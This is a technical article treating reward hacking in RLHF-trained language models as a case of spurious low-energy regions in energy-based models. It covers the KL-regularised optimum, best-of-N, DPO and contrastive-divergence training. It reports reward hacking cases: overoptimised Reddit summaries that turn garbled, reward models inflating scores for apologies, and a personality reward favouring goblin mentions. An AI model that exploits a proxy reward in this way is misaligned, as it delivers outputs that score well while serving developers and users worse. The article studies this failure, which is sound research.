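# Spurious low-energy regions in learned scorers as a model of reward hacking

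## Reward models, policies and energy functions

Reward hacking occurs when a machine learning system scores better and better on the measure it is trained to optimise while doing worse at the task its designers intended. It is clearly visible in language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train one network to predict which answers people prefer and then train a language model to raise that network's score, called the reward. The language model that RLHF aims for is mathematically an energy-based model, with an energy computed from the reward. An energy-based model assigns each possible data point a number, called its energy, and treats points with lower energy as more probable. Such models often give low energy to points that resemble nothing in their training data.

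### Learning a score from comparisons

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, sets out three steps. Developers fine-tune a language model to follow instructions. They collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Then they have the language model generate responses, score each response with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards higher scores. The fine-tuned model from the first step usually supplies both the starting point for this last stage and a fixed standard of comparison, the reference policy π_ref. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here an action is a complete response y to a prompt x.)

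A reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x,y), for a prompt and a response. Nobody tells the network what that number should be. Labellers compare two responses to the same prompt and pick one, and the training assumes that their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If y_w is the response they chose and y_l the one they rejected, then

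P(y_w beats y_l | x) = σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three gives 0.95. Training maximises the probability of the observed choices by minimising −ln σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), averaged over the labelled pairs.

This loss depends only on the difference between two scores. As Lambert points out, adding 100 to every score changes no predicted preference. The zero point is therefore a convention. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early OpenAI experiment with the method. The loss also has no term for a response that appears in no labelled pair. The network still outputs a score for such a response, but that score depends on how the network generalises.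 *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a design in which both responses in each pair come from the fine-tuned model, so the labels concentrate on the kinds of response that π_ref often produces.

The score r is a proxy reward. The true reward is the quality that developers want but cannot measure at scale. Because human verdicts are expensive, many experiments on reward hacking use a "gold" scorer instead of human judges. This is a large reward model whose output counts as the true reward in the experiment.

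### The KL penalty

For each prompt, the reinforcement-learning stage maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over responses drawn from the current policy π. The second term charges the policy for departing from π_ref, and β sets the price. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions P and Q is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y)·ln(P(y)/Q(y)),

the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities under P and under Q. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

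Suppose π_ref gives two possible answers to a prompt, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and optimisation moves the policy to an even split. The KL divergence of the policy from π_ref is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats. If the second answer had started at 0.01, the same even split would give 1.61 nats. The divergence is larger when the second answer starts out rarer, but it grows only logarithmically as that starting probability falls. It also depends on the order of the two distributions, and exchanging them in the first case gives 0.368 nats.

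If the rarer answer, with probability 0.01, scores one point higher than the common one, moving to the even split raises the expected reward by 0.49. The penalty for that move is 1.61 at β = 1, which outweighs the gain, but at β = 0.1 it falls to 0.16 and the gain is larger.

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: it makes the policy less likely to collapse onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those in the reward model's training data. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use the penalty in 2026. The second reason assumes that scores become unreliable for some outputs, and the comparison with energy-based models is meant to explain which ones and why.

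### Energy, temperature and sampling

In the notation of Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, an energy-based model defines a probability by

p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z.

The partition function Z is the sum of exp(−E(x)) over every possible point, and dividing each exp(−E(x)) by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the energy by a temperature T before taking the exponential sharpens the distribution when T is small and flattens it when T is large. For three states A, B and C with energies 0, 1 and 2, the exponentials at T = 1 are 1, 0.368 and 0.135, so Z = 1.503.

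| State | Energy | Probability at T = 2 | At T = 1 | At T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.506 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| B | 1 | 0.307 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| C | 2 | 0.186 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

Suppose a fault in training gives C an energy of −2 instead of 2. At T = 1, C's exponential term rises from 0.135 to 7.389, and Z rises to 8.757. C now has 84% of the probability, and A falls from 67% to 11% although its energy has not changed. All the states share one Z, so an error that lowers the energy of one state also lowers the probability of all the others.

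Unlike the three terms above, the terms for every possible image or paragraph are too many to add up, so researchers draw points with a sampler, which produces examples from the distribution without computing Z. In the simplest form of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which Dai and Du present as the general recipe, the sampler proposes a small random change to the current point. It accepts every change that lowers the energy, and accepts a change that raises the energy by an amount d with probability e^(−d). Z cancels out of the calculation. With the original energies and T = 1, a proposed step from A to B is accepted 37% of the time and a step from A to C 14% of the time. After enough steps the visited points follow p, but if the run stops early, its output still depends on where it began.

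An energy can also reweight an existing distribution, p(x) = p_0(x)·exp(−E(x))/Z, and RLHF fits this form. A short calculation proves that the policy with the highest value of the penalised objective is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x),

a result that *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) states in the same terms. Relative to π_ref, the energy is −r(x,y)/β, and β acts as the temperature. In the earlier example, where π_ref gives an answer probability 0.01 and that answer scores one point higher than the alternative, the formula assigns it about 0.03 at β = 1 and 0.996 at β = 0.1.

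### Reward hacking in a learned reward model

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. One of their examples is a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally. If the proxy counts only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic scores higher than one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the second result. This can't happen when the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, because any set of rooms with a higher proxy reward is then at least as good for the owner.

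Skalse and colleagues prove that, under this definition, a pair of rewards is unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only when one of the two is constant. Almost every learned reward is therefore hackable in principle, and the practical issue is whether optimisation that starts at π_ref reaches a bad policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking relative to the starting point. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs when optimisation breaks that correlation and leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's.

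Stiennon and colleagues documented the effect in a reward model trained on human judgements, using the task of summarising Reddit posts. They optimised a series of policies against an early version of the reward model, varying β to change the amount of optimisation, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Further optimisation made them worse while the predicted preference stayed high, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labellers' choices. This stage, when the proxy reward still rises but the true reward falls, is called overoptimisation.

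The summaries from the policy at the far end of the range, with a KL divergence of 250, are strange. A post by a man who wants to take up gymnastics became "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", followed by a string of complaints. Summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent had the same misspellings and the same closing plea, "pls halp". The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post, but no competent labeller would choose them.

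The failure is more puzzling given another test in the same study, in which the larger of the final reward models scored human-written summaries above copies with the participants' roles reversed 97.2% of the time. The garbled summaries came from optimisation against an earlier version, so the two results concern different networks. Still, they suggest that accuracy on ordinary summaries is poor evidence of accuracy on very unusual ones. A statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), makes a similar general point that a good fit to the observed preferences does not establish what happens once the fitted score is optimised.

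### Blind spots and spurious low-energy regions

A blind spot is a set of responses whose scores the reward model's training data hardly constrains. Garbled complaints about gymnastics are a plausible example, since a fine-tuned summariser would seldom write them and labellers would seldom have judged them. A blind spot need not contain an error. The network may generalise correctly there, or it may score the responses too low, in which case the policy avoids them and little harm follows. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, use the term more narrowly, for places where true utility drops and the proxy reward stays high. In their account, policies get there because strong optimisation pushes them into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered.

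A spurious low-energy region is a set of points that receive low energy, or equivalently high reward, although they are unlike the data or have low true reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A generator has three outputs with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and true acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward mixes true acceptability with a spurious component. It ranks the two common outputs correctly but gives the rare one the highest score. About 96% of randomly drawn pairs would not include the rare output, so the reward would look sound in a check on ordinary samples, but KL-regularised optimisation still shifts probability onto the rare output.

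The two halves of that definition come from different fields. People who train energy-based models ask whether a low-energy point resembles the data, while people who train reward models ask whether a high-scoring response is good. An excellent response can be unlike anything in the preference data, and a familiar kind of response can score higher than it should. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a reward model that came to give high scores to responses containing apologies, which are common in ordinary text. In April 2026 OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a similar scoring error. OpenAI reports in *Where the goblins came from* (2026) that in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality tended to score answers mentioning these creatures above other answers to the same problem. OpenAI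 does not say whether that reward came from a trained network. It is not obvious in either case that the error arose because the training data lacked similar responses.

### One fault or two

Are spurious low-energy regions and reward hacking the same fault, seen from two fields?

For any reward model, reference policy and positive β, the optimal policy provably has the exponential form given above, which is why Dai and Du list KL-regularised fine-tuning of language models among their energy-based models. It follows without further assumptions that a score that is too high corresponds to an energy that is too low, and that the optimal policy gives overrated responses more probability than it would if the scores were correct. However, a real training run may stop well short of the optimal policy.

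The rest of the comparison is an analogy, because the theorem holds for every function r, good or bad, and so cannot explain how a reward model comes to have its errors. The standard training method for energy-based models lowers the energy of data and raises the energy of samples drawn from the model, so regions that the sampler misses can keep a low energy by accident. A reward model usually learns from a fixed collection of labelled pairs, with no sampler to find its errors. The two kinds of scorer may therefore fail for unrelated reasons, or reward models may have the same weakness in a worse form, since their ordinary training includes no search for the missing regions.

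If the analogy holds, reward hacks should cluster among responses that are rare in the preference data, collecting labels for those responses should remove the hacks, and short optimisation runs should make a faulty reward model look better than it is. If most hacks instead resemble the apologies, which are common text with an inflated score, the theorem will still be true, but the training failures of energy-based models will explain little about the hacks.

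## Why a KL-regularised policy is an energy-based model

The formula for the optimal policy takes only a few lines to derive, and the derivation also shows how far any other policy falls short of the optimum.

### The proof and the KL identity

Fix one prompt x and leave it out of the notation. The penalised objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ π(y)·ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Since r(y) equals β·ln exp(r(y)/β), both sums fit under one logarithm:

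J(π) = β·Σ π(y)·ln[π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/π(y)].

The product π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) generally does not sum to one over the responses, so it is not yet a probability. Let Z be its sum, and let π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Writing the product as Z·π*(y) and taking ln Z out of the sum gives

J(π) = β·ln Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π* is the unique best policy and its value is β·ln Z. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), which proposes a sampling method against reward hacking, gives this proof. The proof holds for any r that makes Z finite, which is always the case when responses have a maximum length and finite scores.

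Suppose π_ref gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1 the products π_ref exp(r/β) are 0.600, 0.815 and 0.739, so Z = 2.154 and π* assigns probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. This policy achieves J = ln 2.154 = 0.77. Leaving the policy at π_ref gives J = 0.50. A policy that always answers C scores 2 but incurs a KL penalty of 2.30, so its J is −0.30, which is worse than no training. These two policies fall short of 0.77 by 0.27 and 1.07, which are their KL divergences from π*.

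Maximising the RLHF objective therefore means approximating π*, with closeness measured by KL(π ‖ π*), which averages over the policy's own responses. This penalises a policy heavily for producing responses that are rare under π*, but only lightly for omitting likely ones. A policy that reproduces π* on half of its probability mass and omits the rest scores only β·ln 2, or about 0.69β, below the optimum. Dai and Du note that a network unable to match π* may for this reason concentrate on a few of the high-probability regions of π*.

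Z has too many terms to add up for real text, but it is also the average of exp(r/β) over responses drawn from π_ref, so researchers can estimate it from samples. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 8,192 responses per prompt, reweighted them by the exponential formula, and measured the resulting gold reward without training a policy. The gold reward grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, as it did when the experiment picked the top-scoring response instead. However, a response with a reference probability of one in a million has less than a 1% chance of appearing among 8,192 draws, even if its score would give it a large share of π*.

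### Matching the terms

Tan and Hong (2025) state in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* that the optimal policy is exactly a conditional energy-based model, which has a separate distribution for each prompt. The terms correspond as follows.

| Reward optimisation | Energy-based model |
|---|---|
| Reward divided by β, with the sign reversed: −r(x,y)/β | Energy relative to the base measure |
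| Reference policy π_ref | Base measure, the distribution that the energy reweights |
| KL weight β | Temperature |
| Normaliser Z(x) | Partition function, one for each prompt |
| Best attainable objective, β·ln Z(x) | Free energy with the sign reversed |
| Reinforcement learning | Approximation of the model's distribution |

The temperature here acts on the reward alone. In an ordinary energy-based model, a very high temperature spreads probability evenly over all points, whereas a very high β returns the policy to π_ref. Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

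π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)]·exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the policy unchanged, but doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. If one response scores a point higher than another, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that labellers will prefer it 73% of the time. That one-point lead multiplies the reference policy's odds of producing it rather than the other response by 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A low β can thus make the policy almost always favour a response that labellers are predicted to prefer only moderately.

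With a pass-or-fail reward, such as a unit test result, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of every accepted answer relative to every rejected one by the same factor, e^(1/β), whether or not the accepted answer is correct. As β approaches zero, the optimum becomes π_ref restricted to accepted answers, with their relative proportions unchanged. Tan and Hong use this structure to show that the divergence KL(π* ‖ π), for a policy π of the same exponential form at another temperature, depends only on the two policies' accuracies. If π* has 90% accuracy and the current policy has 60%, the divergence is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.23 nats.

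Any distribution that gives every response some probability is an energy-based model with energy −ln p(y), so the label alone explains little. The result matters because the energy here is a network that developers trained on comparisons, without reference to the policy that would later optimise it. The network's errors enter π* directly, multiplied by 1/β.

### From control theory to language models

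The algebra predates RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) gathers versions that Todorov, Toussaint, Ziebart, Kappen and others published between 2008 and 2012. The construction treats choosing good actions as an inference problem. It attaches to each step of a task a yes-or-no variable meaning "this step was optimal", and sets the probability of "yes" to exp(r), where r is the step's reward and must be at or below zero for this to be a valid probability. Given that every step was optimal, Bayes' rule makes the probability of a sequence of states and actions proportional to its probability under the task's dynamics times the exponential of its total reward.

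*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) applied this view to language models. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Training by reinforcement learning is then variational inference, which fits a manageable distribution to a posterior too complicated to use directly. Korbak and colleagues separate modelling, which defines the target distribution, from inference, which approximates it, and either can fail without the other failing.

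Separating modelling from inference helps to locate reward hacking. If the reward model overrates a bad answer, the modelling has failed, because the target contains the fault and better optimisation reproduces it more faithfully. If training never reaches the target, the inference has failed, and that may hide the modelling failure. Dai and Du connect the temperature β to the modelling failure, observing that it limits how far a policy can exploit an inaccurate scorer.

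*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) samples from an approximation to π* without using reinforcement learning or changing the language model's weights. The method runs several attempts at a task in parallel, uses a small trained network to estimate how well each is likely to turn out, and periodically drops weak attempts and copies strong ones. If the estimates were exact, its output would converge to π* as the number of attempts grew. On three simulated tasks, including online shopping and science experiments, it outperformed prompting and, with enough computation, a standard reinforcement-learning method. A flaw in the reward would distort this method's target in the same way that it distorts the target of training.

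Korbak and colleagues admitted one gap in their account. Earlier experiments had found that expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(π ‖ π_ref) during training, and the Bayesian view did not explain why. Tan and Hong's analysis of an idealised training run supplies a large part of the answer. They consider natural-gradient flow, a continuous form of training that measures each step by the change in the policy's probabilities, and find that the policy at time t is

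π_t(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β_t)/Z_t, where β_t = β/(1 − e^(−βt)).

The temperature β_t starts at infinity, where the policy equals π_ref, and falls towards β, reaching 2β when the product βt is 0.69. A partly trained policy on this path is therefore the exact optimum for a larger KL penalty. Expanding the formula for small departures from π_ref gives a reward gain of about √(2·Var(r)·KL), where Var(r) is the variance of the reward under π_ref. This matches the observed square-root shape. The derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that the gradients have no sampling noise. Neither assumption holds for a neural network trained on a limited number of responses.

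### Best-of-N sampling

Researchers can also optimise against a reward model without training anything. In best-of-N sampling they draw N responses from π_ref, score them and keep the one with the highest score. Let F(y) be the share of π_ref's probability that lies on responses scoring no higher than y, so that F = 0.9 at the 90th percentile. If ties are negligible, the procedure returns y when one of the N draws is y and the other N − 1 all score lower. The probability is

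π_N(y) = N·π_ref(y)·F(y)^(N−1) = N·π_ref(y)·exp((N − 1)·ln F(y)).

This is the formula for π* with r replaced by ln F, the log-quantile of the reward. The temperature is 1/(N − 1) and the partition function is 1/N. Dai and Du accordingly list best-of-N among their energy-based models. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the formula for continuous scores and an exact version for discrete responses, F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N, where F⁻ includes only strictly lower scores. The two formulas nearly agree when each response has low probability, as most long texts do.

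Under best-of-16, a response at the top of the ranking becomes 16 times as probable as under π_ref, while one at the median becomes about 2,000 times less probable. No response can gain more than a factor of N, because only its rank counts. If an error adds 100 points to the score of a response already at the 99.9th percentile, its multiplier under best-of-16 rises from 15.8 to at most 16. Under the KL-regularised formula, the same error multiplies the response's weight, before division by Z, by e^(100/β). Best-of-N experiments are therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning when the reward model's fault is a few extreme scores.

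How far the policy departs from π_ref is also bounded. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) examines the widely used formula for the KL divergence, ln N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 1.84 nats at N = 16. The formula is exact for continuous scores and otherwise an upper bound. In one of the paper's examples, there are two equally likely responses with different scores. The true divergence then never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N becomes, because the most that selection can do is pick the better response every time.

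*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) shows that, under strong assumptions, best-of-N also approximates the optimum for the raw reward, with an effective temperature that falls slowly, roughly as one over the square root of ln N. This is compatible with the temperature of 1/(N − 1) above, which applies to a different reward. In general the match is imperfect. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three outputs, of probabilities 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05, where best-of-N stays measurably short of the best trade-off between reward and KL until N is about 50. The paper's alternative draws N responses and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/β). As N grows, this converges to π* for the raw reward, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

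### Recovering a reward from a policy

The formula for π* also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β·ln(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·ln Z(x).

In the example with answers A, B and C, the first term is −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23 respectively. Adding β·ln Z = 0.77 restores the scores of 0, 1 and 2. The unknown Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The Bradley–Terry model uses only these differences.

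Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built a training method on this cancellation. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy itself to minimise

−ln σ(β·ln(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β·ln(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))),

averaged over the labelled pairs. This is the reward model's loss with the quantity β·ln(π/π_ref), the policy's implicit reward, in place of r. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the established reinforcement-learning method on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue.

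Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the substitution loses no generality. Two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy, and under mild conditions every such family of rewards contains one that can be written as β·ln(π/π_ref). Each policy therefore corresponds to a family of rewards, and a spurious low-energy region can still arise without a separate reward model. The region would be in the policy's own probabilities, and the loss still constrains only the responses in the labelled pairs.

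Dai and Du interpret the DPO loss as a training rule for an energy-based model. The rule lowers the energy of the chosen response and raises the energy of the rejected one, which acts as a negative sample. However, like ordinary reward-model training, it does not search for other regions of low energy.

### Where the theorem applies

The theorem describes the optimum, which a real training run may not reach. Korbak and colleagues point out that π* may not even be a distribution that the network can represent.

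The optimal policy keeps its exponential form if a hard limit on the divergence from π_ref replaces the penalty. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) verifies this for the case where the limit binds, with the temperature set so that the divergence exactly meets the limit. The choice of divergence matters more, since Dai and Du show that only KL, within a broad class of divergences, gives an exponential form. Others give, for instance, power laws, under which a given error in the score would have a different effect on probability.

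The simple formula fails when the environment involves chance. The policy fully controls a chatbot's single response, but the outcome of an agent's action may depend on luck. Suppose one action always earns 1 point, a second earns 3 points a fifth of the time and otherwise nothing, and π_ref chooses them equally often. Applying exp(r/β) to whole sequences at β = 1 gives the second action a 64% share, although it earns only 0.6 points on average, because the formula reweights the probabilities of the outcomes as well as those of the actions. Levine describes this as risk-seeking behaviour. If the environment's probabilities are held fixed, the correct optimum uses each action's expected reward, and the second action's share falls to 40%.

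The reference policy must also stay fixed. Some algorithms penalise the distance from the previous version of the policy instead, which makes each update π_{k+1}(y) ∝ π_k(y)·exp(r(y)/β). After k updates from π_ref the result is

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(k·r(y)/β).

If the KL penalty is measured from the previous policy at each update, the energy accumulates, and after k updates the effective temperature is β/k, which falls towards zero. The answer from the earlier example, which starts at probability 0.01 and scores one point above its only alternative, reaches 0.996 after ten updates at β = 1, as it would with a fixed reference at β = 0.1. Such a penalty slows the policy's changes but doesn't give it a stopping point. The usual RLHF recipe, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, subtracts β·ln(π/π_ref) from the reward, with π_ref fixed, and maximises the result with PPO. PPO also limits the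 size of each step, but this affects only how the policy approaches the optimum, which the fixed penalty helps determine.

Korbak and colleagues show that, without a penalty towards a fixed reference, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or spreads it over several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse, and it means the objective has no finite-temperature target. It would occur even with a perfect reward. With a learned reward, the policy collapses onto whatever the reward model rates highest, however rarely π_ref would have written it.

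## How training leaves low energy in places it never samples

An energy-based model is usually trained by maximum likelihood, which adjusts the network's weights to make the training examples as probable as possible. Because all points share one partition function, this requires low energy at the examples and higher energy almost everywhere else. The examples show where energy should be low, but finding points whose energy is too low requires sampling from the model. Training misses any such points that the sampler doesn't reach.

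### The two-part gradient

Let θ stand for the network's weights. Since p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z, the average negative log-probability of the data is

L = (mean of E(x) over the data) + ln Z.

Training reduces L, and for this it needs the derivative of each term. The first is easy to compute. For the second, differentiating the sum that defines Z gives

∂ ln Z/∂θ = (1/Z)·Σ exp(−E(x))·(−∂E(x)/∂θ) = −Σ p(x)·∂E(x)/∂θ.

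The last sum runs over every possible point, but it is also an average over points drawn from the model. The full gradient is therefore

∂L/∂θ = (mean of ∂E(x)/∂θ over the data) − (mean of ∂E(x)/∂θ over samples from the model).

Each training step moves θ against this gradient, which lowers the energy of the data and raises the energy of the model's own samples, called negative samples. *Confronting the Partition Function*, a chapter of the 2016 deep-learning textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, points out that raising the energy of the negative samples counteracts the first term's tendency to lower the energy everywhere by a large constant. When the model's distribution matches the data's, the two terms cancel and training stops.

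With exact samples, this procedure corrects its own errors. A region with far too little energy has a high probability, so many negative samples come from it and training quickly raises its energy. However, exact samples take a lot of computation. They come from a Markov chain, a sampler such as Metropolis–Hastings in which each point depends only on the one before, and the chain must run until its starting point no longer affects the samples. The textbook suggests perhaps 100 steps at every weight update for a simple model of a small image patch, and calls this computationally infeasible. Practical methods use samples that take less computation, but these may never come from the region with the error.

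### A region the sampler cannot reach

Suppose three states, A, B and C, lie in a row. All the data are at A, which has energy 0, while B has energy 3 and C has energy −2. The values of exp(−energy) are 1, 0.050 and 7.389, so their sum Z is 8.439 and C has 88% of the probability, although it never occurs in the data.

Now take a sampler that starts at A and makes a single Metropolis–Hastings move. It proposes a step to the left or right with equal probability and stays put if the step would leave the row. It reaches B with probability ½·e^(−3), or 2.5%, and otherwise stays at A. It cannot reach C. If training adjusts the three energies directly with a step size of one, the first update changes them on average as follows.

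| State | Energy | Probability | Change with exact samples | Change with a one-step chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.118 | −0.882 | −0.025 |
| B | 3 | 0.006 | +0.006 | +0.025 |
| C | −2 | 0.876 | +0.876 | 0 |

Two updates with exact samples cut C's share to 29%, but after 1,000 updates with the one-step chain it is still 51%. Even that drop happened only because A's energy fell, since C's energy is still −2. By then the average update has shrunk to about 0.0005, so training looks finished, even though the model would produce C about half of the time.

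The one-step updates also raise the energy of B, which separates A from C. Before the 1,000 updates, a chain that leaves A needs 82 moves on average to reach C, and afterward it needs about 4,100. A barrier of height 10 would raise the average to about 88,000, because the number of moves grows exponentially with the barrier's height. Running the chain for a few more steps therefore doesn't help when the barrier is high.

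For simplicity, the example treats its three energies as separate numbers. In a neural network, the energies all depend on the same weights, so an update at A can raise or lower the energy of C. Generalisation may therefore remove an error that no negative sample reached, or create a new one.

### Spurious memories and unlearning

Researchers encountered this problem in the early 1980s in a model of memory. A Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield introduced in 1982, consists of units with the value +1 or −1, and the connections between pairs of units determine the energy of each pattern of values. Storing a pattern adjusts the connections to lower that pattern's energy. To recall it, the network starts from a fragment and flips units when doing so lowers the energy, until it reaches a minimum.

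Storing several patterns also creates minima that nobody stored, known as spurious memories. One kind blends three stored patterns by giving each unit the value it has in at least two of them. For a large network and random patterns, the blend's energy is about three quarters as far below zero as a true memory's.

In *'Unlearning' has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*, Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer (1983) simulated a remedy for spurious memories in networks of 30 to 1,000 units. The network settles from a random starting pattern, and a weak, sign-reversed version of the learning rule then raises the energy of the pattern it has reached. Repeating these steps suppressed the spurious memories and made the real ones easier to recall. *Unlearning Increases the Storage Capacity of Content Addressable Memories* found that the procedure also substantially increased how much information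 such a network could store.

Unlearning is close to the second half of the maximum-likelihood gradient, though how often a settling network reaches a minimum depends on how many starting points lead to it, not strictly on its probability. Starting at random lets the procedure find minima far from any stored pattern. Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison proposed in the same year that dreaming sleep serves a similar purpose. *Confronting the Partition Function* notes that no neuroscientific experiment has proved this. The idea does explain why some researchers call negative samples "fantasy particles".

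### Contrastive divergence

In *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (2002), Hinton objected to running chains until they converge because it is slow and because the resulting samples vary so much that their noise swamps the gradient. Contrastive divergence starts each chain at a data point rather than at random and runs it for one full step of Gibbs sampling, which redraws some of the variables at random given the current values of the others. The end point serves as the negative sample. Because it closely resembles the data point it came from, much of the noise cancels when training subtracts one from the other.

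The method approximately minimises

KL(P₀ ‖ P) − KL(P₁ ‖ P),

where P₀ is the distribution of the data, P₁ is their distribution after one step, and P is the model's. It worked well in practice. Models of handwritten digits trained this way, combined with a simple classifier, misread 1.1% of test images, compared with 5.1% for a nearest-neighbour method. Hinton acknowledged that the figure was somewhat optimistic because the test images had also guided the choice of network.

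Hinton warned that a model might accidentally assign high probability to distant regions that no chain had visited. He thought this unlikely if the surface of log-probabilities was smooth and training fixed both its height and curvature at the data. He suggested, as an optional improvement, running long chains without any data to find and remove such regions, which is much like unlearning. He also warned that a slowly mixing chain can make the contrastive divergence small even when the model is far from the data, as in the three-state example.

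The paper's simulations are weak evidence about regions far from the data. Hinton applied one update to each of 1,000 small random networks, and the likelihood of the data fell in only two. But those networks had eight visible units and so only 256 possible inputs, far fewer than even a tiny image allows. In a more revealing experiment, Hinton fitted a model to clusters of points on a grid with one position left empty, and long sampling runs from the fitted model put points in the gap. This may not have been an error, since a person shown the grid might fill the gap too, but it shows that training can give low energy to a place without data by generalising from the pattern around it.

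The 2016 textbook treats such regions as the main failing of contrastive divergence. It calls them spurious modes and defines them as regions with high probability under the model but low probability under the process that generated the data. Their distance from the data depends on how the sampler moves. Gibbs sampling can change one variable by a large amount but cannot change all of them together, so the textbook recommends measuring distance by the number of edits.

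The textbook also reports a more favourable result from *On Contrastive Divergence Learning* (2005). Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton found that contrastive divergence settles on different weights from maximum likelihood, but that the bias was small in the Boltzmann machines they tested. These are networks whose energy, like a Hopfield network's, depends on pairwise connections. They suggested using contrastive divergence early in training, to save computation, and longer chains to finish. For deep networks, Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues found in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (2020) that long chains drifted from realistic images to unrealistic ones with lower energy. This is evidence against Hinton's hope that smoothness would prevent distant errors in these networks.

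### What other negative samplers miss

Dai and Du show that most training methods for energy-based models have gradients of one form,

(mean of ∂E(x)/∂θ over the data) − (mean of ∂E(x)/∂θ over samples from q),

and differ mainly in the negative sampler q. Maximum likelihood uses the model itself as q. Every other choice gives the wrong gradient wherever q differs from the model.

| Method | Source of negative samples | Errors it tends to miss |
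|---|---|---|
| Contrastive divergence | A few chain steps from the data | Those far from the data or behind a barrier |
| Pseudolikelihood | Data points with one variable redrawn | Those that several simultaneous changes would reveal |
| Score matching | A vanishingly small step from each data point | Those outside the immediate surroundings of the data |
| Persistent chains | Chains continued from the previous update | Those the chains have not yet reached |
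| Noise-contrastive estimation | Reweighted data and noise | Those where the noise rarely falls |
| Learned sampler | A second network trained to imitate the model | Those the second network omits or has yet to find |

Bradley–Terry training also uses the rejected responses as negative samples. However, the papers on spurious modes are about generative models, mostly of images, so applying their findings to reward models is an inference.

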